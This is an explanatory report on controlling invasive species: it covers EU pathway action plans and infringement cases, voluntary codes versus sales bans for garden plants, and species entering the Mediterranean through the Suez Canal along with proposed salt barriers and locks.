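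Officials finished a boating plan early, and Defra's *GB Non-Native Species Pathway Action Plan* (2020) is marked as final. Yet in June 2025 the British governments opened a consultation on all five plans as drafts. Defra (2025) describes the plans as best practice guidance, and the consultation's outcome document, *Summary of responses and government response*, states that they do not change legislation. They rely on boat owners, anglers and shops to follow them voluntarily, except where existing law applies.

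In its *Pathway Action Plan consultation response*, the conservation coalition Wildlife and Countryside Link argues that the revised plans should build on progress made since the first versions. It also asks for actions that involve Great Britain's Non-Native Species Inspectorate, which did not exist when officials drafted the boating, angling and zoo plans.

### Missing plans and court cases

By March 2021, almost two years after the deadline, only ten states had sent plans to the Commission, including the United Kingdom, which had since left the EU. In June 2021 the Commission opened infringement procedures against the other 18. European Boating Industry's *Biodiversity* lists Germany, France, Spain, Poland and Belgium among them. Germany and Belgium had both published rankings of their pathways in 2018, so their delay came after the analysis.

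Many states told the Commission that a lack of money had delayed their work on the regulation. Nineteen of them estimated their spending on it from 2015 to 2018, with figures from €17,000 to €40 million. The Commission warns against comparing these figures because states counted different things. It lists funding and a shortage of local and regional staff among the main obstacles.

Member states seem to have responded slowly to legal pressure. According to the European Commission (2022), 12 member states had adopted and sent plans by February 2022, and 15 had not. In January 2023 the Commission decided to take six states to court: Bulgaria, Ireland, Greece, Italy, Latvia and Portugal. Agence Europe's *Six Member States referred to Court of Justice for failure to act* notes that they had already received several reminders. The case against Italy, which EurLexa dates to March 2023, concerns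 the duties to adopt a plan and to send it to the Commission.

In November 2024, the Court of Justice ruled in *Commission v Bulgaria* (2024) that Bulgaria had failed to adopt, carry out and send an action plan, and had failed to set up a proper surveillance system for listed species. The court ordered Bulgaria to pay the legal costs but imposed no fine. To seek one, the Commission would have to bring a second case showing that Bulgaria had not complied with the judgment. A state could therefore miss the deadline by more than five years without a financial penalty beyond legal costs.

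*Recent progress in managing invasive alien species in the EU* (2026), the European Environment Agency's latest review, covering 2019 to 2024, reports that all member states have formally complied by choosing at least one priority pathway and putting action plans in place. Escapes of pets and ornamental plants are still the most common priorities. Among accidental transport pathways, states most often target soil and other habitat material, hitchhikers on boats, and fishing equipment.

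The agency's review is based on reports that states had to submit by 1 June 2025. Portugal and Romania missed that date, and the European Commission opened new infringement procedures against both (*March infringements package*, 2026). The review covers all member states, so both had presumably reported before it was published.

A state can have a plan but take little action on pathways. Romania's plan has 41 measures, each with targets and indicators, but does not tie them to particular priority pathways. One measure is to develop detailed plans for the priority pathways, but Article 13 required Romania to have done most of this by 2019.

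### Have the plans reduced introductions?

In 2021 the Commission considered it too early to judge the regulation's effect. It had compared a baseline of where listed species lived, drawn up in 2013, with states' reports of where they lived at the end of 2018, and found no significant change. This comparison can't show whether the plans work, because states did not have to adopt them until 2019.

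The 2025 reports allowed a better comparison, but they still don't isolate the effects of the plans. The European Environment Agency found that some species had continued to spread, including the raccoon, the Egyptian goose and the Asian hornet, while others had spread less. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues are more critical. Their preprint, *Regulation 1143/2014 has yet to curb the European Union's invasive species crisis* (2026), concludes that most listed species are still spreading. They blame inconsistent enforcement, too little money and reliance on a slow, politically burdened list, and call for a shift towards managing pathways.

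Continued spread is weak evidence that the plans have failed. At least 68 of the 87 species in the agency's review had reached the EU before 2019, so the plans could not prevent their first arrival, only slow their movement between and within member states. For more than 30 per cent of the species, states reported natural spread from a neighbouring country as a pathway of introduction. Cleaning boats and informing pet owners will do little to stop species, such as the raccoon, that are already crossing borders on their own.

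The clearest successes in the review concern species that had already arrived. States carried out more than 300 rapid eradications, and the agency counts 188 of them (60 per cent) as successful, including cases in which some of the organisms survived or the species later came back. Even complete eradications are evidence for early detection and quick action, which other articles of the regulation require, rather than for the pathway plans.

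The plans were not designed to measure whether fewer species arrive. Austria's indicators track whether officials have implemented each measure. In Croatia, the indicator for several measures is whether the relevant sectors have received training. These indicators can show that a state has neglected its plan, but a state could train every port worker and still receive just as many species. The UK government has the same difficulty with its broader invasive species strategy. In its delivery plan for environmental targets, Defra describes the strategy's contribution as "not quantifiable in isolation" and promises yearly figures on actions.

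Counting new arrivals would be more informative, but the counts depend on how hard each country searches. In the first round of reports, states recorded very different numbers of listed species on either side of a shared border, which the European Commission took as a sign of gaps in surveillance.

Because some states adopted their plans late, researchers could test whether the plans work. About ten states had plans by early 2021, and new arrivals in those states could be compared with arrivals in the others during the years before the others adopted theirs. Researchers would need to adjust for search effort and for the likelihood that the prompt states were already better at controlling invasions. If fewer species arrived on fishing equipment in countries that had made it a priority, but arrivals by pathways left out of their plans stayed the same, the plans would be a more likely explanation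 than a general improvement in biosecurity.

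## Do voluntary codes stop garden plants from escaping?

Article 13 lets EU countries include codes of good practice in their pathway plans, and the garden plant trade has had such codes since 2002. In Belgium, hundreds of horticultural professionals signed one within two years. But no published study appears to show that any of these codes has reduced the number of plants that escape. The evidence for legal bans on sales is a little stronger, but it also covers what nurseries sell, not what grows in the wild.

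### How garden plants get out

Garden plants can escape when wind, birds or water carry their seeds out of the garden, or when people dump cuttings or surplus pond plants that then take root. Plants also escape from botanic gardens. The Council of Europe's *Code of conduct on horticulture and invasive alien plants* (2011) gives the example of Oxford ragwort, a hybrid of two Sicilian species that Oxford University's botanic garden grew in the early eighteenth century. It spread into the city and later along the railways.

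Streams can carry plants away from a garden for as long as people grow them there. *Waterborne spread of introduced plants from a large ornamental garden* (Walker and Cook, 2026) reports 42 naturalised garden plants on the banks downstream of a garden in northern England. It traces 14 of these to the garden, so better practice there would not have stopped most of the others.

Horticulture accounts for 19 per cent of the introduction events that McGrannachan and colleagues counted, but most garden plants never establish in the wild. *The horticultural trade and ornamental plant invasions in Britain* (2007) covers a random sample of 534 non-native ornamental species on sale in the nineteenth century. Botanists had recorded 27 per cent of them (about 144 species) growing outside cultivation, and 30 per cent of those (about 43 species, or 8 per cent of the sample) had established.

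The species that escaped had been on sale more often than the others, both in the nineteenth century and in recent times. Market frequency predicted escape well, but it predicted only weakly, or not at all, which escaped plants went on to establish. Biology mattered at both stages. For example, annuals were more likely than other plants to escape but less likely to establish.

The effect of sales can take decades to appear. *A century of the ornamental plant trade* (Dehnen-Schmutz, Touza and colleagues, 2007) followed 506 species through British nursery catalogues at 20-year intervals from 1885 to 1985. Species were more likely to start invading if many nurseries sold them and their seeds were cheap. Both effects were stronger 20 years after the catalogue listing than at the time of the listing.

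A plant that many nurseries sell ends up in many gardens, and each garden is another source of seeds. A low price may increase propagule pressure in the same way, because more people buy the plant. But cheap plants may also escape more often because of their biology, since a species that nurseries can propagate easily is cheap to produce and may spread easily in the wild. If so, raising the price would prevent fewer escapes than one would expect from the statistics.

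*Rhododendron ponticum* became invasive slowly, and a nursery that assessed it in 1800 would have had little reason to stop selling it. According to Dehnen-Schmutz and Williamson's *Rhododendron ponticum in Britain and Ireland*, the shrub probably reached Britain from Spain in 1763, when it was expensive and not fully hardy. Selection and crossing with other rhododendrons made it hardier. By the second half of the nineteenth century it was cheap, and people planted it as an ornament, as cover for game and as rootstock for other rhododendrons. It now affects 52,000 hectares in Britain, more than half of them in nature reserves, according to the Council of Europe.

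### What signatories agree to do

American trade representatives, scientists and non-profit organisations drafted the St. Louis codes in 2001 and ratified them in 2002. The codes have separate versions for nurseries, gardeners, landscape architects, botanic gardens and governments. The Council of Europe wrote the European code with EPPO, an intergovernmental organisation for plant health, as a model for national codes. Belgium's code came out of AlterIAS, a project that the EU and Belgian authorities funded.

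| Code | Growers and sellers | Gardeners |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | Assess plants new to North America before marketing them; phase out agreed invasive species; breed and promote alternatives | Ask for non-invasive plants; remove invasive ones from their land; don't trade known invaders |
| European | Identify and label plants correctly; stop stocking agreed invasive species; offer substitutes; dispose of plant waste carefully | Learn about the problem through the trade's publicity |
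| Belgian | Stop selling or planting 28 species; inform customers about other invasive plants; promote alternatives; report possible new invaders | Can sign up individually |

The codes differ most in how they determine which plants a nursery should stop selling. The form in Missouri Botanical Garden's *Voluntary Codes of Conduct For Nursery Professionals* (2002) has five blank spaces for plants that the business will phase out within one buying season. This duty applies only to species that nursery associations, government, academics and conservation groups have agreed are a threat. Missouri Botanical Garden's *Voluntary Codes of Conduct For The Gardening Public* gives gardeners the simpler task of finding out which plants are invasive locally and replacing them.

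Belgium instead has a fixed list of 28 plants that all the federations consulted could agree to give up. EPPO explains that the list is limited because the trade would not immediately have accepted a ban on every invasive plant. It includes about 70 per cent of the species on Belgium's black list of invasive plants and 30 per cent of those on its watch list.

Halford, Mathys and colleagues (2011), in *The Code of Conduct on invasive plants in Belgium*, describe the 28 as plants of low or medium economic value. Signatories may keep selling a further 29 invasive plants, on a second list, if they warn customers about them. These include *Rhododendron ponticum* and cherry laurel, a popular hedge plant. In *Socio-economic survey on invasive ornamental plants in Belgium* (Halford, Heemers and colleagues, 2011), 48 per cent of nursery owners and managers called cherry laurel economically important.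 Japanese knotweed, which signatories must stop selling, appeared in only 3 per cent of the catalogues in the same survey. Many nurseries could therefore sign without losing much income.

The Belgian code also has no outside checks, and signatories monitor themselves. They may sell off existing stock and can resign at any time, after which they can no longer use the project's logo and posters. The code does not cover exports.

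### Who has heard of the codes, and who has signed

The goal of the St. Louis codes, according to EPPO, was for most American horticultural firms to take part within ten years. Early awareness was low. In March 2005, Burt, Muir and colleagues interviewed staff at 54 San Francisco Bay Area nurseries by telephone for *Preventing horticultural introductions of invasive plants* (2007). Only 7 per cent had heard of the codes, although many national trade bodies had endorsed them.

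The same nurseries reported taking an average of 2.4 of seven measures adapted from the code. Sixty-nine per cent had encouraged customers to use non-invasive plants, and 39 per cent had phased out plants that experts considered invasive. None had tried to breed alternatives. Since so few knew about the code, it can't explain most of this behaviour. The answers may be too favourable, because the researchers did not check the nurseries' stock.

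A campaign can raise awareness considerably. *The Code of Conduct on Invasive Alien Plants in Belgium* (Halford, 2013) reports surveys of more than 600 people before and after the AlterIAS campaign. The table shows how many had heard of a code of conduct on invasive plants.

| Group | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurseries | 10% | 56% |
| Managers of public green spaces | 13% | 73% |
| Landscape architects and garden contractors | 15% | 69% |
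| Amateur gardeners | 7% | 24% |

The increases are large, although the two years are not quite comparable because the 2010 survey asked about such codes in general, before Belgium had its own. Two years into the campaign for the code, 975 partners had signed up, including 481 horticultural professionals and 442 gardeners. Halford estimates that about 10 to 30 per cent of nurseries in trade federations and 25 to 35 per cent of municipalities had joined.

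Other countries took up the European code unevenly. EPPO's *Results of the survey on the implementation of the Code of conduct* (2011) covers 33 replies from 22 countries, and 12 respondents said their country had or planned a national code. Countries without one may have been less likely to reply.

All these figures measure participation. A nursery that signs a code may never have sold the listed plants, or its customers may buy them elsewhere once it stops selling them. Even if all sales stop, the plants already in gardens will keep producing seeds. Halford concludes that the Belgian code works for the 28 listed species if enough people take part, but supports this with counts of partners and survey answers, not counts of plants sold or found in the wild.

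### What stays on sale

Florida provides a more direct test of a voluntary agreement, and the result was discouraging. In 2001, conservation advocates and trade associations in the state agreed to urge nurseries to stop selling 45 invasive species. Burt and colleagues cite a 2005 follow-up study that found most of the species still openly on sale and substantially more nurseries stocking at least one of them.

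A Dutch code for water plants did better. *Evaluating stakeholder awareness and involvement* (2014) reports promising compliance with the code's bans on particular species, but problems with correct labelling. A shop trying to follow the bans can still sell a banned pondweed if its supplier has mislabelled it. The partners also complained of infrequent meetings and too little guidance.

The largest survey of the market, *Invaders for sale* (Beaury, Patrick and Bradley, 2021), covers the United States. It searched Google and a database of nursery catalogues for 1,285 plants that governments or experts had identified as invasive. The searches ran from August 2017 to December 2019, more than 15 years after the St. Louis codes, and found 61 per cent of the plants on sale. The 1,330 sellers included at least one in each of the 48 contiguous states.

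| Legal status | Plants searched for | On sale | Share on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the federal list of noxious weeds | 98 | 20 | 20% |
| Regulated only by one or more states | 590 | 323 | 55% |
| Unregulated | 597 | 435 | 73% |
| All | 1,285 | 778 | 61% |

The figures for plants regulated only by states come from subtracting the federal weeds from the total for all regulated plants.

The survey shows that voluntary action had not taken most invasive plants off the market. Only 4 per cent of the nursery offers found through Google had a label identifying the plant as a problem. But the results don't measure what the St. Louis codes achieved, because Beaury and colleagues did not record which sellers had signed and counted a plant as available if a single seller offered it. The share of plants available would stay the same even if a code persuaded nine out of ten sellers to drop a plant.

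The lower share for regulated plants suggests that bans reduce sales, which is how Beaury and colleagues interpret it, but there are other possible explanations. Some regulated plants are farm weeds that arrived by accident and that nurseries never wanted to sell. Officials may also avoid banning popular plants. The unregulated plants with the most sellers were panicled hydrangea and Japanese maple, which are popular in gardens and may do little harm.

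In 93 per cent of cases where a seller offered a regulated plant, the seller was outside the states that regulated it. Sellers may be obeying the law, but the figure is weaker evidence of that than it seems, because many of these plants are legal almost everywhere. Chinese silvergrass, for example, was available from 140 sellers in 37 states, and only Connecticut regulated it. A better test would compare how often nurseries sell the same plant in states with and without a ban, allowing for differences in climate and the number of nurseries.

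### The trade's case for codes

Burt and colleagues give several reasons why self-regulation could work. Garden plants are mostly decorative, so a nursery can replace an invasive shrub with a harmless one that customers like just as much. Nurseries also deal directly with the public and can benefit from a green reputation. In their survey, 75 per cent of respondents said a green image encouraged them to take preventive measures, compared with 42 per cent who mentioned avoiding regulation.

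Many nurseries seem able to afford substitutes for invasive plants. In the Belgian survey by Halford and colleagues, 44 per cent of nurseries estimated that invasive plants made up no more than 5 per cent of their sales. Withdrawing these plants would not threaten their business, according to 45 per cent, while 32 per cent said it would.

A code can also start before a government is ready to legislate. Belgium's code began in September 2011, almost five years before the EU adopted its first list of banned species. Growers who helped to write the code's list have less reason to resist it, and they can warn scientists about new plants that spread quickly in their nurseries. A code can also cover habits that a sales ban doesn't, such as how a contractor disposes of cuttings.

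Safe substitutes can be hard to find because the traits gardeners like, such as reliable growth, pest resistance and low maintenance, also help plants invade. A nursery that replaces one vigorous plant with another may therefore introduce a new invasive species. In a Canadian study, *Investigating the efficacy of voluntary initiatives for reducing horticultural introductions*, gardeners generally preferred ground-cover plants with invasive characteristics.

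### The case for bans

A nursery that stops selling a popular plant may lose customers to one that still sells it. A ban removes this disadvantage by applying to both, which may be why 54 per cent of the Belgian nurseries that already knew about invasive plants favoured legislation and only 20 per cent opposed it. These answers may overstate the trade's support for legislation, as Hulme, Brundu and colleagues (2018) warn in *Integrating invasive species policies across ornamental horticulture supply chains* that surveys can miss the intense lobbying that takes place before a ban.

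Free riding also affects the assessments of new plants that nurseries are expected to arrange under the St. Louis code. An importer who pays for an assessment usually can't stop competitors from selling the same plant once it has passed. Hulme and colleagues compare two countries that require assessments by law. New Zealand, where the industry pays, has approved fewer than 100 new plants since the late 1990s, while Australia, where the government pays, has approved more than 1,500. Charging importers discourages new plants, though it probably keeps out harmless ones too.

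Online sellers are hard for any local code to reach. Beaury and colleagues found more invasive species offered on eBay (281) than by any other seller. Many offers on the big marketplaces came from individuals and soon disappeared. Someone who sells a few seedlings from home is unlikely to belong to a trade association or to care about losing a logo. A ban at least gives an authority grounds to make the marketplace or the seller remove the offer.

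Bad publicity could penalize nurseries that break a code, but only if customers can find out which ones they are. Hulme and colleagues report that codes for the nursery trade have never included independent monitoring with public results. Careful nurseries therefore get little reward for taking part, and careless ones have little reason to worry about being exposed.

Bans have some of the same weaknesses as voluntary codes when nobody enforces them. Hulme and colleagues cite an assessment of more than 1,000 American nurseries in which fewer than half complied with rules on invasive species. Beaury and colleagues found 146 species on sale in states that regulated them. Exemptions also weaken bans. Cogongrass is on the federal noxious weed list, but 33 sellers offered it, often as a red-leaved variety that some states exempt because growers have described it as sterile. The variety may be able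 to turn invasive again.

Like the Belgian drafters, lawmakers tend to leave out the plants that earn the most money. Britain proposed banning the sale of 15 species but banned only five, all water plants. The trade association OATA kept three species with annual sales of more than $4 million off the list. The trade also argued, reasonably, that some of the 15 were already so widespread that a ban would achieve little. Hulme and colleagues expect the ban to have the most effect on floating pennywort and water primrose, the least common of the five, and think the others will need an eradication campaign as well.

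Short lists can also mislead buyers. Dehnen-Schmutz (2011) warns in *Determining non-invasiveness in ornamental plants to build green lists* that people may assume any unlisted plant is safe. This applies equally to a ban on five species and a code that covers 28.

### Comparing and combining them

No published study appears to compare a code with a ban for the same plants in similar places. The Florida agreement and the American sales survey suggest that bans work better, but Florida is only one case, and the survey compares different kinds of plants. The Dutch results suggest that a ban without inspections might do no better than a code with committed members.

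Researchers could compare regions that introduce a code, a ban or neither, and make unannounced checks of nurseries' stock before and after the code or ban begins. They could also search stream banks and roadsides near gardens, as Walker and Cook did. The searches might have to continue for decades, given the delays that Dehnen-Schmutz and colleagues found. Sales would change much sooner, so a government that wants an early answer would have to rely on sales data, even though they measure escapes only indirectly.

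Hulme and colleagues recommend using both bans and voluntary codes, depending on how far a plant has spread. After an independent assessment, a government would ban the sale of high-risk plants that are still rare in the wild and try to eradicate them, because stopping sales can still make a large difference at that stage. A ban can no longer contain high-risk plants that are already widespread, so nurseries would agree voluntarily to stop selling them, and any that remained on sale would carry a red label. Plants with an uncertain risk would carry an amber label while botanists watched for escapes.

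## How does the Suez Canal let species into the Mediterranean, and can that be controlled?

About 500 alien species have probably entered the Mediterranean through the Suez Canal, more than by any other pathway. The canal should be easier to control than the spread of garden plants, which millions of people grow, because it has a single operator, Egypt's state-owned Suez Canal Authority. Yet Egypt has built no barrier against alien species, and no international body has made it build one.

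### How the barriers disappeared

The canal opened in 1869 and joins the Red Sea to the Mediterranean. One of the engineers who surveyed the route wanted locks at both ends, but the commission that examined the plans in the 1850s chose a design without any, so water, ships and animals can move between the seas without passing through a lock.

Biologists call the movement of species through the canal Lessepsian migration, after Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French diplomat who led its construction. Most of these species travel north into the Mediterranean. The CBD scheme classifies species that swim or drift through the canal as alien species that arrived by corridor, though some ecologists would count them as native.

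At first, salt in the canal kept many species from getting through. The canal runs through the Bitter Lakes, which were a dry, salt-covered basin before 1869. Water flooding the basin dissolved the salt and made the lakes too salty for many marine organisms. The Nile created a second obstacle by pouring fresh water into the sea near the canal's northern end. In August 2015, on the day Egypt opened an enlarged canal, Sarant reported that the two obstacles together had kept Red Sea species out for about 80 years.

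Some species got through much earlier. Biologists recorded the first Red Sea rabbitfish in the Mediterranean in 1924. Of the 14 alien species first recorded there in the first decade of the twentieth century, 13 had come through the canal. The salt and fresh water probably slowed the invasion without stopping it.

The lakes became less salty as the salt bed dissolved and water flowed through. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mediterranean Sea ecology altered by invasive species* also attributes the drop to the canal's widening and the water that Egyptian farms and cities flushed into the lakes. The Great Bitter Lake is now about 4.1 per cent salt, only slightly more than the eastern Mediterranean's 3.8 to 3.95 per cent.

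Egypt removed most of the second obstacle when it dammed the Nile at Aswan in the 1960s. The dam reduced the flow of fresh water into the eastern Mediterranean, which made the sea there saltier, according to Zawya's *The environment and the new Suez Canal*. The dam also holds back nutrients, and *Molecular Evidence for Lessepsian Invasion of Soritids (Larger Symbiont Bearing Benthic Foraminifera)* reports that the resulting nutrient-poor water suits many tropical species.

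Meanwhile, the canal's operators kept enlarging it for bigger ships.

| Date | Depth | Cross-section |
|---|---|---|
| 1869 | 8 m | 304 m² |
| Mid-1960s | 15.5 m | 1,800 m² |
| 1980 | 19.5 m | 3,600 m² |
| 2001 | 22.5 m | 4,800 m² |
| 2010 | 24 m | 5,200 m² |

By 2010 the canal's cross-section was 17 times its original size. The 2015 project added a parallel channel, so the canal now has two channels along 113 km. A larger channel can carry more water and therefore more larvae, including those of species that live in deep water as adults.

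### How many species have come through?

More than 1,000 alien species have entered the Mediterranean, over 500 of them through the canal, according to the most recent count. The count appears in *The Eastern Mediterranean Marine Environment Under Climate Pressure* (Agamy, Argyrou and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of experts that the Cyprus Academy of Sciences, Letters and Arts brought together.

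These figures closely match an earlier inventory whose methods are well documented. *Validated Inventories of Non-Indigenous Species (NIS) for the Mediterranean Sea* (Galanidi, Aissi and colleagues, 2023) combined lists from Mediterranean countries, which were checked by national experts and specialists in each group of organisms. It left out 65 doubtful species, along with species known only from empty shells or from ships' hulls, leaving 1,006 species observed by the end of 2020.

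They then assigned each species to the pathway by which it most likely first reached the Mediterranean, using published evidence where possible and expert judgement otherwise. A species with two likely pathways counted as half under each. On this basis, roughly half of the species came by corridor and almost a third as stowaways.

Not all of these species have formed lasting populations. *Established non-indigenous species increased by 40% in 11 years* (Zenetos, Albano and colleagues, 2022) classed 751 alien species as established by the end of 2021 and another 242 as casual, mostly because biologists had found them only once or twice.

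### Did it swim or come by ship?

A fish larva can drift through the canal on a current or travel through it in a ballast tank, and it looks the same either way. *Clinical Marine Toxicology* gives the usual rule of thumb that mobile species moved by themselves and species that live attached to a surface came on ships. But many attached animals, such as mussels, have larvae that drift, and fish can travel with ships.

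Pensoft Publishers' *Shipped through the Suez Canal* (2025) describes a study of the more than 100 Indo-Pacific fish species that have crossed the canal and become established in the Mediterranean. Both currents and shipping helped to spread them, and in some regions shipping raised the odds of spread up to sixfold. Ships may therefore have carried some of these fish part of the way.

Dividing species between pathways when their route is uncertain, as Galanidi and colleagues did, affects the totals. Suppose experts split a hypothetical 200 species equally between the canal and ships, adding 100 to each total. The canal's total would be 100 too low if all 200 had swum through it, or 100 too high if all had come by ship.

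The canal was closed to ships from 1967 to 1975, so any species that came through it in those years must have swum or drifted. The closure could therefore provide a partial check on which species can spread without ships. However, biologists often find a species years after it arrives, which would make it hard to tell which ones entered during the closure.

Published totals for the whole sea differ only moderately. *Parasites of pufferfish, Lagocephalus spp. and Torquigener flavimaculosus of the Israeli Mediterranean* puts the number of Red Sea species in the Mediterranean at 400 to 500 by 2020. Counts that cover different areas differ much more. *Biological invasions* attributes over 60 per cent of the alien species in Tunisian waters to the canal. Galanidi and colleagues would class many of the same species as unaided in the central Mediterranean, because they spread there by themselves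 from the east. The review of EU seas by Outinen and colleagues attributed only 2 per cent of alien species to corridors. All three figures can be right, but the 2 per cent figure on its own would suggest that the canal hardly matters.

### Enlargement and warming

According to Galanidi and colleagues, the yearly number of newly recorded alien species more than doubled between 1990 and 2020. It reached 30 in 2002 and 2005. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus battles invasive lionfish as Mediterranean waters warm* (2026) reports a recent estimate of one new species every two weeks, or about 26 a year. These figures include species that arrived by pathways other than the canal.

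It is unclear whether enlarging the canal caused the increase. *Numerous new records of tropical non-indigenous species in the Eastern Mediterranean* cites a study of fish from the Red Sea that corrected for how hard biologists had searched and found a constant rate of arrival from about 1930 to 2010, even though the canal grew several times larger in that time. But Galanidi and colleagues cite a model of fish that live near the seabed in which the true rate of arrival rose, especially after 2000.

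Michel Bariche, a marine biologist at the American University of Beirut, doubts that enlarging the canal explains the recent wave of species. In Nature Middle East (2020), he attributes it to the loss of the natural barriers and probably also to damaged habitats, overfishing and climate change. The timing partly supports him, since a large influx reached the eastern Mediterranean in the late 1990s, before the 2001 enlargement and during an abrupt rise in sea temperature.

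The effect of the 2015 enlargement is even harder to judge. New records seemed to level off during the 2010s, but the average delay before biologists report a new species ranges from about four years for fish to almost ten for segmented worms, so an inventory that ends in 2020 will have missed many of the species that arrived after 2015.

The surface of the Mediterranean has been warming by about 0.3 to 0.4°C per decade, which helps tropical species that come through the canal survive the winter and spread north and west. ABC News' *The Mediterranean's warming waters are drawing hundreds of invasive species* (2026) cites the regional fisheries commission's finding that invasive species had been present for decades but spread faster after the early 2000s, as the sea warmed. Slower warming would limit this spread, but new species could still enter. A barrier in the canal could reduce arrivals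 even if the sea kept warming, though it would not affect the species already there.

### What the new species have done

Researchers have measured the ecological effects of only a few of these species. The best evidence concerns two species of algae-grazing rabbitfish. They make up about a third of the weight of fish on rocky seabeds in Israel, and 83 to 95 per cent of the weight of plant-eating fish at sites in Turkey. *Clinical Marine Toxicology* reports that they have almost eliminated the only native plant-eating fish by competing with it for food.

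A survey of 1,000 km of Greek and Turkish coast found 65 per cent less of the tall algae that shelter other species, and 40 per cent fewer species, where rabbitfish were abundant than where they were scarce. Rabbitfish prefer warm water, so some of the difference could come from temperature. But they visibly strip rocks of algae, so they probably caused much of the loss.

The nomad jellyfish, which biologists first recorded in the Mediterranean in the 1970s, causes more obvious economic damage. It has formed large swarms off the south-eastern coast every summer since the early 1980s. The swarms clog the pipes that bring cooling water into power stations, and fishing crews sometimes throw away a whole catch because it is full of stinging jellyfish.

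The silver-cheeked toadfish can kill people who eat it. It is one of five pufferfish species from the Red Sea and Indo-Pacific that now live in the Mediterranean. Turkey pays fishers to catch pufferfish, but a fisheries scientist quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Invasive species become permanent residents in Mediterranean* says the fish can no longer be removed.

Lionfish have spread quickly since about 2012, reaching the far western Mediterranean by 2022. Fishers in Cyprus complain that lionfish have replaced red mullet and other fish that customers like. A study in Greek waters found that lionfish eat many native species, but a predator's diet doesn't show how far prey populations have fallen.

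It can be hard to tell whether a species has invaded at all, as with the small mussel *Brachidontes pharaonis*. In the early 1970s it was about 250 times rarer than a native mussel on rocky ledges in Israel. It later covered the same rocks, and the native mussel became scarce. Yet one genetic study suggested that *B. pharaonis* is also native. Zenetos and colleagues keep it on the alien list because the study sampled a limited area, and because shell specialists had studied the region for so long that they would probably have noticed a native population.

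Some fisheries benefit from the new species. According to Green Prophet's *Invasive species of the Mediterranean Sea*, these species make up as much as 80 per cent of the catch in parts of south-western Turkey, and fishers in Lebanon earn money from goatfish and lionfish. ABC News reports that lionfish fetch high prices in some countries. Researchers would need to compare total earnings before and after the new species became common to know whether fishers are better off overall, because the new species' share of the catch would also rise if native fish declined.

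### Restoring the salt barrier

Bella Galil, an Israeli marine biologist, has proposed making part of the canal very salty again. Egypt was building desalination plants along the canal in 2020, and Galil told The Christian Science Monitor that it could channel the concentrated brine left over from making fresh water into the canal. Bariche, who disagrees with other scientists about the effect of enlarging the canal, also considers a very salty stretch the best and most cost-effective control.

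It is less clear whether there would be enough brine. The Great Bitter Lake holds about 3.5 billion m³ of water, and in 2021 Egypt invited bids for 17 desalination plants that would together produce 2.8 million m³ of fresh water a day. If they also produced that much brine and sent it all to the lake, it would take more than three years to match the lake's volume. Water flowing through the canal would carry some of the salt away, and plants far from the canal could not contribute. A narrow stretch of canal would need less brine, but ships and currents might mix it with ordinary seawater more quickly. Engineers would have to model the flow to find out whether the lake or the stretch of canal could stay salty enough.

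The brine could also do harm. Agamy and colleagues warn that large discharges from desalination plants can destroy coastal ecosystems, and they recommend technologies that produce little or no brine. If Egypt followed this advice, it would have less brine for a barrier. A lake salty enough to stop marine organisms would also kill many that live there now. The barrier would not stop larvae in ships' ballast tanks, because they stay in the tank water.

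### Locks

Locks would reduce the flow of water through the canal and the number of larvae that drift with it. Deccan Herald's *A rising flood of invasive species* reports that Panama expected to pay $3.2 billion for modernised lock equipment, and argues that locks at Suez should cost less because the land is flatter. That comparison leaves out delays to ships, which could cost Egypt more than the construction if ships chose other routes.

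Locks alone may not be enough, since fish can pass through when the gates open for ships. The study that Bariche was commenting on reports a new wave of fish invasions through the Panama Canal as well as through Suez, although Panama has locks. In an article reposted by York University, Galil suggests combining the two ideas in a section with gates at both ends and very salty water in between. This would use much less brine than a whole lake, but every large ship would have to stop there.

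Neither design has been tested at Suez. The early history of the Bitter Lakes is the best evidence that a salt barrier can work there, and it suggests that such a barrier would slow arrivals but not stop them. That could still be worthwhile, because it would lower propagule pressure.

### The appeals over the 2015 enlargement

In 2014, when Egypt was planning the new channel, Galil and 17 colleagues published an appeal in the journal *Biological Invasions*. According to Amwal Al Ghad's *Suez Canal expansion scheme threatens ecosystem, human activity in Mediterranean*, they accepted that the project would go ahead and probably help Egypt's economy. They asked Egypt to first assess the project's environmental impact and ways to reduce the damage. They also urged the countries that had signed the relevant treaties to press for an assessment under regional supervision.

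One of the 18 scientists wrote in the World Economic Forum's *How to stop the Mediterranean's invasive species* (2014) that public information about the enlargement did not mention an impact assessment. Scientists and environmentalists also appealed to the European Commission. According to the Deccan Herald, Egypt promised to provide the information by May, but EU officials later said they had still not received a definitive report.

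An assessment of the new channel would have had limited power, because species had already been coming through the canal for almost 150 years and the assessment might have covered only the additional ones. It could still have examined whether a salt barrier was practical while Egypt was already paying to dig. Regional supervision mattered because Egypt would otherwise have been judging a project it badly wanted, while other countries would bear much of the harm.

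Egypt has also resisted official statements blaming the canal. A 2007 draft under the United Nations' Mediterranean Action Plan stated that the greatest influx of invaders resulted from the opening of the canal. Deccan Herald reports that in later talks, Egyptian officials said they would not sign an updated plan unless it left out wording about invasive species coming through the canal.

### What the treaties require

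Egypt belongs to three treaties that bear on the canal:

- The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to take "all measures necessary" to prevent, reduce and control introductions of species that may cause significant and harmful changes, including accidental ones.
- The CBD requires its members to prevent the introduction of harmful alien species, and to control or eradicate them, as far as possible and as appropriate. It also has them take account of projects' environmental effects.
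- The Barcelona Convention covers the Mediterranean itself. Its members adopted an action plan on species introductions in 2003, and a later version promises coordinated measures to prevent and control invasions.

The first duty is the strongest, but it doesn't specify what a canal operator has to do. Egypt could argue that locks are not "necessary" because nobody has shown that they would work, or not "appropriate" because of their effect on world trade. No Mediterranean country appears to have brought a legal claim to test these arguments.

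### Plans in 2026

Experts now mostly recommend measures that deal with ships and the species that have already arrived. Agamy and colleagues list early warning systems, removal of invaders from protected areas, enforcement of ballast water rules, better hull cleaning, and new markets for invasive fish. They name the Suez Canal Authority among the bodies that should act, but their summary of measures doesn't include a barrier in the canal. Sigmalive's *Warming Mediterranean waters fuel rise of invasive species* likewise mentions ballast treatment, hull paint and fishing policy.

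Treating ballast water and cleaning hulls could reduce the number of stowaways, but would not stop animals from swimming through the canal. Removing lionfish can protect a reef for a while, but more can arrive from elsewhere in the Mediterranean.

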